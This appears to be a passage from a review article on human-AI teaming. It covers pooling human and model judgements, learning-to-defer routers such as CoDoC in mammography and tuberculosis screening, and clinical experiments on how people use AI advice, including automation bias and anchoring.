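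These two figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the largest acceptable gap by finding the value that gave the best mean on the same data. A gap of zero would have meant almost always using the algorithm, and a very large gap always combining, so the best value was almost certain to match or beat both alternatives. The best gap was also twice as large in the second test, at 0.188, so one test's value may not suit another algorithm or set of photographs. Even so, a person somewhat worse than an algorithm can still improve its results, while someone much worse usually can't if both get equal weight.

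### Predicting research results

People and models can draw on different knowledge when they forecast results they haven't seen. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested combining human and model judgements on BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience experiments. Each question is a choice between a published abstract and a version of it with altered results. The data included 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists, who also rated their confidence.

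Three Llama 2 language models answered the same questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the researchers used the version of the text that each model assigned the higher probability as its answer, and the size of the difference between the two probabilities as its confidence.

They combined the answers with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each member contributes a number x whose sign shows which version it chose and whose size shows its confidence. The probability that the first version is real is

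1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

where the weights b are fitted to other questions with known answers. If b₀ is 0 and both members have a weight of 1, a person who chooses the first version with confidence 0.3 and a model that chooses the second with confidence 0.8 give it a probability of 38%. Extra members only need extra terms, so the method works for teams of any size.

All three models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. Yet adding a human improved all seven teams of one, two or three models, and pairing a model with a human helped more than pairing it with another model. Without confidence scores, teams with a human no longer reliably beat model-only teams. On these questions, confidence scores helped show when to follow the less accurate member.

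The importance of confidence seems to depend on the task and the method. Yáñez and colleagues also applied their regression to the most distorted images from the 2022 experiment, and removing confidence made no difference to the human-machine teams. Steyvers and colleagues had found that the classifier's confidence improved accuracy on the same images. Yáñez and colleagues point out that the classifiers gave high probabilities to most of their answers, so the regression had little variation in confidence to use.

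The BrainBench result comes from conditions chosen to suit a team. The researchers avoided the best available models and used the questions on which humans and models were closest in accuracy, because a much more accurate partner might leave the other with nothing to add. Pooling barely improved the human forecasts in the ForecastBench data described earlier, so asking people and models to forecast separately does not guarantee a gain.

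### Independence by design

In a pooling study, the person judges each case without seeing the AI's answer, and a formula combines their two answers. A radiologist who spots a tumour still reports it when the classifier calls the scan healthy, and the formula can use her answer. The person and the AI may still make some of the same errors, but the person can't copy the AI's. Pooling therefore shows how much a team could gain from the differences that already exist between their errors.

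To achieve that gain outside a study, a team needs a human answer to every case and a record of each member's past accuracy. Zöller and colleagues note that clinics may not have reliable information on past performance. People might also put less effort into their answers if they knew a formula would combine those answers with an AI's, and data from people who answered alone can't show whether this happens.

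Pooling also takes the final decision away from the person, which many hospitals and courts would not accept. If a physician sees the pooled list and then chooses a diagnosis, the list becomes advice, and the physician may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Averaging often helps in face matching, but Phillips and colleagues cite experiments in which people supervising an algorithm overruled its correct decisions, even though they knew it was generally more accurate than they were. Amin and colleagues separate the new information an AI system offers from the distortion in how a person uses it. Pooling studies measure what a formula can gain from that information but not the distortion, because the person never sees the AI's answer.

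## Studies that route each case to the human or the AI

Unlike pooling, routing needs a human answer only for the cases it sends to the human. Usually, the AI answers every case and gives a confidence score. The router uses that score, and sometimes the case itself, to estimate whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right. If the human's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, the human answers the case without seeing the AI's output. Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

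### Who is more likely to be right on this case

People are more likely to be wrong on some cases than on others, and these may be the same cases the AI tends to get wrong. The rule of referring every case on which the AI's confidence is low does not account for this. It comes from research on classifiers that can decline to answer, which usually assumes the same penalty for every declined case. For a human-AI team, that would mean the person is equally likely to be right on every case.

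Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of four kinds, and the AI's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind. The numbers are invented.

| Scans | Number | AI right | Human right | Change in right answers if the human reads them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 200 | 60% | 55% | −10 |
| Unusual anatomy | 100 | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 84% | 90% | +18 |
| Clear | 400 | 98% | 90% | −32 |

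The AI alone gets 834 scans right and the human alone 830. A router that refers every scan on which the AI's confidence is below 65% sends the human the 200 blurred ones. The total falls to 824 because the human is even less likely than the AI to be right about those scans. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the most accurate rule refers a case only if the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. Here, that means referring the scans with unusual anatomy and the ordinary ones, which brings the total to 872.

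That rule needs 400 human readings. If the hospital has time for only 200, it should start where a reading adds most. Reading the 100 scans with unusual anatomy adds 20 right answers, and reading 100 of the ordinary scans adds 6, bringing the total to 860. Using the same 200 readings on the AI's least confident answers would have reduced the number of right answers.

A router can also take workload into account by adding a penalty for each referral. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for referring a case at α + β if the expert is wrong and β if the expert is right. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a referral is worthwhile only if the human's chance of error is at least 10 percentage points lower than the AI's. The router then refers only the scans with unusual anatomy, and the team gets 854 scans right with 100 human readings.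 A hospital can raise β until its staff can handle the number of referrals.

### Learning to defer

In practice, nobody knows the human's chance of being right on each new case, so the router has to learn it. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a classifier h and a router r on the team's errors. If x is the case, y the true answer and m the expert's answer, the team's expected loss is

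L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1} ]

Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The team's error is the classifier's when the router keeps a case (r = 0) and the expert's when it defers (r = 1). Training requires cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. If the expert has information that the classifier lacks, the router must learn to predict from x alone when that information tends to help.

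Minimising this loss directly is computationally hard. Standard training improves a model through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually changes no answer and no referral, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. The best classifier and the best router also depend on each other, since the router determines which cases the classifier handles.

Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and replacing the loss with a smooth one. For each training case, the replacement rewards the model for giving a high score to the true answer and, if the expert was right, to "defer" as well. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of showing a tumour and the expert has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. The best scores are then 0.7/1.8 = 39% for "tumour", 0.3/1.8 = 17% for "healthy" and 0.8/1.8 = 44% for "defer", so the system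 defers. They prove that the replacement is consistent, meaning that a model flexible enough to minimise it exactly would make the same decisions as one that minimised the original loss, but this guarantee does not cover a real model trained on limited data.

An earlier paper, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), compared learning to defer with learning only to decline. At each deferral rate, the model that learned to defer was more accurate, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker and a classifier that answered every case. Mozannar and Sontag object that the method doesn't let the classifier adapt to the expert and that its loss function isn't consistent.

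### Training a model to be strong where people are weak

A developer could instead train the most accurate classifier possible, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two on each case. This works if the classifier is flexible enough to learn every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails because the classifier can only draw a straight boundary between the two answers. The expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained alone is trained on both groups and fits neither. If the classifier and router are trained together, the router can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can fit the smaller one well.

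To illustrate the possible benefit of routing with invented numbers, suppose the expert is right on all 60 cases in the larger group, and the router sends those 60 to the expert and the other 40 to the classifier.

| Classifier | Right on the larger group, of 60 | Right on the smaller group, of 40 | Right alone, of 100 | Team right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 42 | 28 | 70 | 88 |
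| Trained with the router | 30 | 38 | 68 | 98 |

The specialised classifier makes a better team with the expert, even though it is less accurate on its own. A hospital that compared the two classifiers by their standalone accuracy would pick the wrong one for working with the expert, but the specialised classifier would do worse if the expert were away.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar tested this kind of joint training in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). According to Gupta's (2020) *Research summary*, it helped most when the model was too simple to learn the whole task. Deeper models gained little or nothing from it, but didn't do worse. On CAMELYON16, a medical image dataset, the gains grew when the researchers treated some errors as more serious than others, as a missed diagnosis is in medicine. Today's large models are not simple, so the case for joint training now depends more on differences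 in the seriousness of errors and on information that only the human has.

### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic system, because the regulator approved a fixed version or the manufacturer won't share it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, which adds a router to an existing system and uses only that system's confidence score.

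The router learns from past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how the AI and the clinician compare, weighting sensitivity and specificity as the hospital chooses. It then defers to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better. Cancers are rare in screening, so a small set of past cases may fit many ranges equally well. CoDoC chooses among these ranges by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases, but it improved results on new cases when the sets were small.

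The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers simulated CoDoC using the decisions readers had already made.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
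| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the strongest result. The team found as many cancers as double reading, with about 200 fewer false alarms, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The sensitivity setting found about 14 more cancers than double reading but gave about 250 more false alarms.

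Dvijotham and colleagues' claim that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading, using 15% of one reader's workload, is weaker than it sounds. At that setting, CoDoC found 64.4% of cancers and double reading found 67.6%, so CoDoC missed cancer in about 13 more women. This result passed the statistical test because a loss of up to five percentage points counted as acceptable, which is a generous margin for missed cancers.

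CoDoC also outperformed both the radiologists and the AI in two American tests. In one, the AI had been trained on British and other American data and did worse on the new population. The radiologists there could also consult three-dimensional images. After learning from 8,783 local cases, CoDoC raised sensitivity from the radiologists' 50.0% to 56.9% at similar specificity, and referred fewer than half of the cases. In the other, it raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with no loss of sensitivity, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

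### Decision referral in German screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a router with two thresholds, an approach they call decision referral. The AI clears a mammogram as normal if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it as suspicious if the score is above the upper one. A radiologist reads the rest.

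They developed the system on mammograms from six German screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two others. The table gives three of the sixteen pairs of thresholds they tried.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
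| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

On both measures, the AI was worse than the radiologist, but the team was better than either at the main setting. This was possible because the AI was more accurate than the radiologist on the examinations where the AI was confident.

The sensitivities cover only cancers that the screening programme had found. The data omit any cancer that both original readers missed, so the simulation can't show whether the AI would have flagged it or confidently cleared it.

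The simulation also made the AI's confident decisions final. Leibig and colleagues propose that, in practice, radiologists would receive a prefilled normal report for a mammogram the AI had cleared, and a warning after dismissing one it had flagged. Radiologists could then correct the AI's mistakes but also dismiss its correct warnings. Because the AI would be advising on these cases rather than deciding them, the simulated gain may not carry over.

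Both mammography studies used AI systems from 2022 or earlier. Google funded the CoDoC study and Vara funded the decision referral study, and both companies had an interest in the results. Researchers have since applied the idea to judging the stage of liver scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a router that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring.

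A router can also give the AI the cases the person is unsure about. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this as one of several arrangements with four radiologists who had two to five years of mammography experience. They report that AI assistance improved performance in every arrangement. However, the radiologists had already seen the AI's output and could revise their answers on the cases they kept, so the design can't separate the effect of routing from that of advice.

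### When the score can't tell right from wrong

A trial of CoDoC on tuberculosis screening shows that routing can fail even with plenty of data. It covered 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged from chest X-rays who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points with little change in sensitivity, but required one human reading for every three or four people. It didn't improve the other two systems, which were the most accurate.

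Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better router could have helped. They gave the router an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves, and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. It still barely improved on the two AI systems alone, so no rule that used only their confidence scores could have helped much.

The radiologists may still have corrected some of those systems' mistakes, since a confidence score may not show where the human would do better. In the hospital example, suppose the AI gave the blurred scans and those with unusual anatomy the same confidence of 63%. The human is right on 67% of the combined group, so the router would refer all 300 scans and gain 10 right answers. With separate scores, it gained 20 by referring only 100. A router that examined the scans themselves might still tell the two kinds apart.

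Such failures are likely to become more common as AI systems improve and opportunity shrinks. Peng and colleagues' theorem implies that calibrated scores alone can't rule them out. It is therefore worth checking for usable differences before installing a router, as in the tuberculosis test.

### New experts and a diet of hard cases

A router learns from the past performance of particular people, so its referrals can become worse when the staff change. If the hospital in the example hires someone who is right on only 65% of scans with unusual anatomy, referring those 100 scans gives 5 fewer right answers than leaving them to the AI, instead of 20 more. CoDoC did well on a mild version of this test. For British readers whose decisions were not used in training, it improved every individual's sensitivity, specificity or both, with average gains of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points respectively.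 But these readers worked in the same screening programme as the readers in the training data, so their strengths were probably similar.

Collecting a long record for every new expert is expensive, and recent research tries to reduce the need for one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert answers in training and controls how work is divided, and another that allocates questions to language models. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change while the router is still learning. This work mostly concerns whether a router can learn the right rule from its data, and that rule is useful only while the data still describe the people on duty.

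Routing may also change how accurate people are. In both mammography simulations, the human answers came from radiologists reading the full run of cases, most of them easy. A radiologist who saw only referred cases might tire sooner, lose a sense of what a normal scan looks like, or guess from the referral that something is wrong. With fewer scans to read, they might also spend longer on each and do better. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among referred examinations as in the whole population, which removes one reason to expect a change, but they assume in their simulation that the radiologist's answers would stay the same.

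In the hospital example, with the limit of 200 readings, routing added 26 right answers. That gain would disappear if the human's accuracy on those 200 scans fell by 13 percentage points. A trial has to measure how people perform on the cases they receive, because researchers can't infer this from their old answers.

### How people choose what to hand over

A person can also decide which tasks to delegate to the AI, which requires judging the AI separately on each kind of task. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) used an online experiment with 611 participants to test whether people do this.

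Each participant played a farmer who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For one crop, they received a useful hint that temperature doesn't matter and wind matters a lot. For the other, they had to work out the relationship themselves. They saw 20 past rounds with the AI's predictions and errors, then made 10 practice predictions for each crop with feedback. In the 10 rounds that could earn them a bonus, they made their own predictions and then chose, separately for each crop, whether to use the AI's instead. They couldn't see the AI's prediction before choosing.

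For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was equally good on the easy crop but made large systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors should not affect anyone's decision about the easy crop, but they did:

| Pattern of unavoidable random error | Easy-crop predictions delegated when the AI was good at both | Delegated when the AI was bad at the hard crop |
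|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Large but rare | 52% | 41% |

Participants delegated poorly even when the AI was good at predicting both crops. When random errors were small and constant, their own predictions for the easy crop were off by 7.8 units on average and the AI's by 2.5, yet they kept more than half of the predictions for themselves. Delegating every prediction was the best policy because nobody could expect to beat the AI on that crop in the long run.

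The mistake didn't always lead participants to delegate less to the AI. When it was good at the hard crop but bad at the easy one, participants in some conditions delegated more of the hard predictions than when it was good at both. Its failures on a task they understood may have made the contrast between its performance on the two crops clearer. These online participants had only a few minutes' training on invented crops, and a radiologist who has used the same system for years may judge it better. But if the pattern holds for professionals, a developer who improves an AI system on one task could change how often people use it on another, even if its accuracy on that second task stays the same.

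## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

In most experiments in which people decide with AI advice, they do worse than the AI would have done alone. Deciding with advice should still be easier than choosing in advance which tasks to hand over, because the person can compare the AI's answer with their own.

### What the average experiment finds

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria. Among other things, each paper had to report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The 74 papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and describe 106 experiments, which yield 370 comparisons.

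The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If diagnostic scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

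| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where the human was the better member | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was the better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

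The average team therefore achieved augmentation but not complementarity. About 85% of the comparisons involved decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but the 34 creation comparisons were too few to show that those teams beat their better member.

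Results differ most by whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same procedure and equally accurate AI advice for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

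Part of the split may have a simpler explanation. Someone who usually sticks to their own answer will score about as well as they would alone, which is better than the AI if they are the stronger member and worse if they are the weaker one. This can't explain the whole split, because the bird team beat its better member by nine points.

The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation in how teams compared with their better member reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular team. Choosing the better member after seeing the scores also makes the standard slightly too high, because the higher score is partly luck. Publication bias is unlikely to have caused the negative result, since journals would presumably prefer experiments in which the team did well.

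In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Its findings are therefore about AI advice, and they don't contradict the gains researchers find when a formula pools independent answers.

The loss may also have depended on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI systems, notes that the same meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. It also cites a 2021 study in which teams didn't outperform the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even in cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where one might expect human judgement to help most.

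Newer experiments haven't reversed the pattern. The automated update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. Teams beat humans alone by a g of 0.53. Across 54 experiments, they fell short of their better member by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 after eight outliers were removed. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone, so the 0.53 may be too high.

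AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. These are small checks for a database of 420 papers. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind current ones.

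### What clinicians do when the AI disagrees

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets in which every clinician first answered alone, then saw the AI's output, and then gave a final answer. These steps show where a team loses its advantage, which average scores can't. The table gives all eight possible outcomes for two of the datasets. In one, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel growths with help from a real AI tool.

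| Human alone | AI | Final decision | Code | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 000 | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 001 | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 010 | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 011 | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 101 | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 110 | 11 | 173 |
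| Right | Right | Right | 111 | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

A team beats the AI if its right overrides (101) minus its wrong ones (010) exceed the shared right answers it abandoned (110) minus the shared mistakes it corrected (001). For the knee scans, the first difference is 202 − 238 = −36 and the second is 11 − 1 = 10, so the radiologists finished with 46 fewer right answers than the AI. Following the AI corrected 46 of their own mistakes and introduced only 21, a gain of 25. After subtracting the same 10, they had 15 more right answers than they had unaided.

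With AI advice, the endoscopists gave 775 more right answers than the AI and 359 more than they had given unaided. When they overrode the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, a net gain of 703 over the AI. The other 72 came from 418 readings where they had first agreed with the AI and then changed their minds, correcting 245 errors and introducing 173. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same clip.

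| Dataset | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 39% |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 59% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79% |
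| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 83% |

Only the last three teams did better than either member alone. In the other four, clinicians who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right. These results match the meta-analysis, since the AI was the stronger member in all four teams that failed and the human was the stronger member in all three that succeeded.

Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it, but their counts suggest something different. The radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 cases where they and the AI disagreed, so they were willing to overrule the AI but poor at choosing when. If they had kept every answer they shared with the AI and tossed a coin on every disagreement, they would have scored 78.3% on average, one percentage point more than they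 did.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these data. First, the reading counts for knee scans, ECGs and spinal X-rays are higher than the stated numbers of clinicians and cases imply. The knee counts, for example, add up to 1,548, although 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would give 1,440. Second, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real system, for spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy, had the largest gains over the better member. This may be because a real system's mistakes come with signs that a clinician can recognise, such as a poor image, which simulated mistakes could lack, but two studies are too few to tell.

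### Automation bias, anchoring and lost independence

Anchoring on one's own view is the opposite of automation bias. The person keeps a wrong answer even though the AI has the right one. The counts from the seven datasets show how often each happened. The last two columns cover only the cases the AI got wrong, and give the share that the clinician got right before and after seeing the AI's output.

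| Dataset | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Accepted it when it was wrong and they were right | AI errors caught alone | AI errors caught with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | 73% | 66% |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 14% | 33% | 29% |
| Bleeding risk | 37% | 15% | 57% | 49% |
| Capsule endoscopy | 34% | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 34% | 22% | 73% | 63% |
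| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 36% | 52% | 42% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 78% | 86% |

In the four teams that failed to beat the AI, anchoring hurt performance more than automation bias did. Those clinicians kept 59% to 84% of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. The endoscopists judging bowel growths had by far the worst automation bias, yet they achieved complementarity because they also accepted most of the AI's corrections. A warning that makes people more sceptical of AI could therefore reduce automation bias but increase anchoring.

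The last two columns matter more for a team meant to catch the AI's errors. In six of the seven datasets, including two of the three successes, clinicians caught fewer of the AI's errors after seeing its answers than they had alone. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.2%, but the share of the AI's errors they caught fell from 52% to 42%.

This loss of independence could be greater in ordinary use, where people often see the AI's output alongside the case and never form a separate opinion. For example, a reader in breast screening may assume that a film the AI has not marked is clear. Experience may not protect people from the AI's errors. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which both experienced and inexperienced readers were prone to follow an AI system's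 wrong classifications.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

The clinical counts show that when people disagree with the AI, they overrule it in the wrong cases, and an experiment with 227 professional radiologists helps explain why. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked the radiologists to estimate the probability of various medical conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. Depending on random assignment, they saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used no other information. The researchers treated the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists as the right answer.

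The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had access to useful information that the AI lacked.

The experiment also allows an unusually direct comparison between pooling and advice. The researchers fitted a formula that combined the AI's estimate with the one each radiologist made without the AI. On the accuracy scale used in the face-matching studies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the formula scored 0.88. The formula's score is slightly inflated because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same data, but it suggests that combining the two sets of estimates can improve on the AI alone, a gain the radiologists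 did not achieve when they saw the AI's estimates.

The average stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but worsened the judgments of those who were confident without it that nothing was wrong.

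To find out how the radiologists combined the two opinions, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log(final odds) = b · log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d · log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI gives a particular estimate when the condition is present than when it is absent. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and all of the AI's evidence was counted as new. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored that both opinions came partly from the same image.

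Giving AI advice too little weight can't by itself explain why the advice sometimes did harm, because someone who responds weakly to new evidence still moves in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can send them the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist who has seen only the X-ray puts the chance at 40%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. If she ignores the overlap, she treats 30% as further evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate, and with the estimated weights her final answer rises to about 50%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray, so if the AI is usually more accurate than she is, she should have moved down towards 30%.

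The radiologists' actual estimates followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although it should have lowered them. The radiologists showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues studied in theory, and they also gave the AI too little weight.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. If the radiologist in the example had given the AI's evidence full weight while still ignoring the overlap, her estimate would have risen to 72%. Telling people to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse when the AI is unsure.

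Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This conclusion is specific to the AI system they tested, which dates from 2019, and to how these radiologists used it. The answer key is also a human consensus, so it may count a mistake that radiologists commonly share as correct, though the main results held under several other ways of building the key. Results also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI's help.

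### Physicians and language models

A classifier gives its answer unprompted, but a physician using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, what to tell it and how much of the reply to believe. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbot use with 50 physicians, who worked through complex written cases. Half had only their usual reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used the model.

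In one trial, physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That comparison was a secondary analysis, and its confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

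Unlike most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, this one didn't even find clear augmentation. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, anchored on their first list of possible diagnoses, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. Anchoring would fit the results from the seven clinical datasets, but in this trial some physicians may never have got the right suggestion from the model.

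A sister trial had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. The task may also matter, since a management plan is closer to the open-ended creation tasks on which teams did better in the meta-analysis.

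Kim and colleagues looked more closely at how often people leave out correct suggestions. Six radiology residents examined 40 difficult brain MRI scans, half with an ordinary internet search and half with a search tool that ran on GPT-4. They could name up to three diagnoses for each scan, and they included the right one in 61.4% of cases with the GPT-4 tool and 46.5% without it. The tool mentioned the right diagnosis in 73 of the 113 cases with usable records, but the residents left it out of their answers in 13 of those 73. The tool missed the right diagnosis in the other 40 cases, and the residents found it in 10 of them.

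The right suggestion wasn't easy to spot, because the model mentioned between seven and eight diagnoses per case on average. The residents also had to describe the scan to the model, and in 9% of cases their description was inaccurate. One resident described a malformed blood vessel as outside the brain tissue when it was inside. After an error like this, the model's mistakes are no longer independent of the resident's, because its answer is based on the same inaccurate description.

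These trials all used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A more capable model could help physicians more, but it would also be harder for them to outperform. In the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model didn't consistently outperform the model alone in studies that compared the two. They also warn that, although documentation quality improved, notes written with a model's help still had factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36%.

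### Trying to improve the advice

Most attempts to improve AI advice change what the person sees or when they see it. The most popular change is to add explanations, because a person who sees the AI's reasons might notice when they are bad. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the team's performance, whether the team was compared with the human alone or with the better of the human and the AI.

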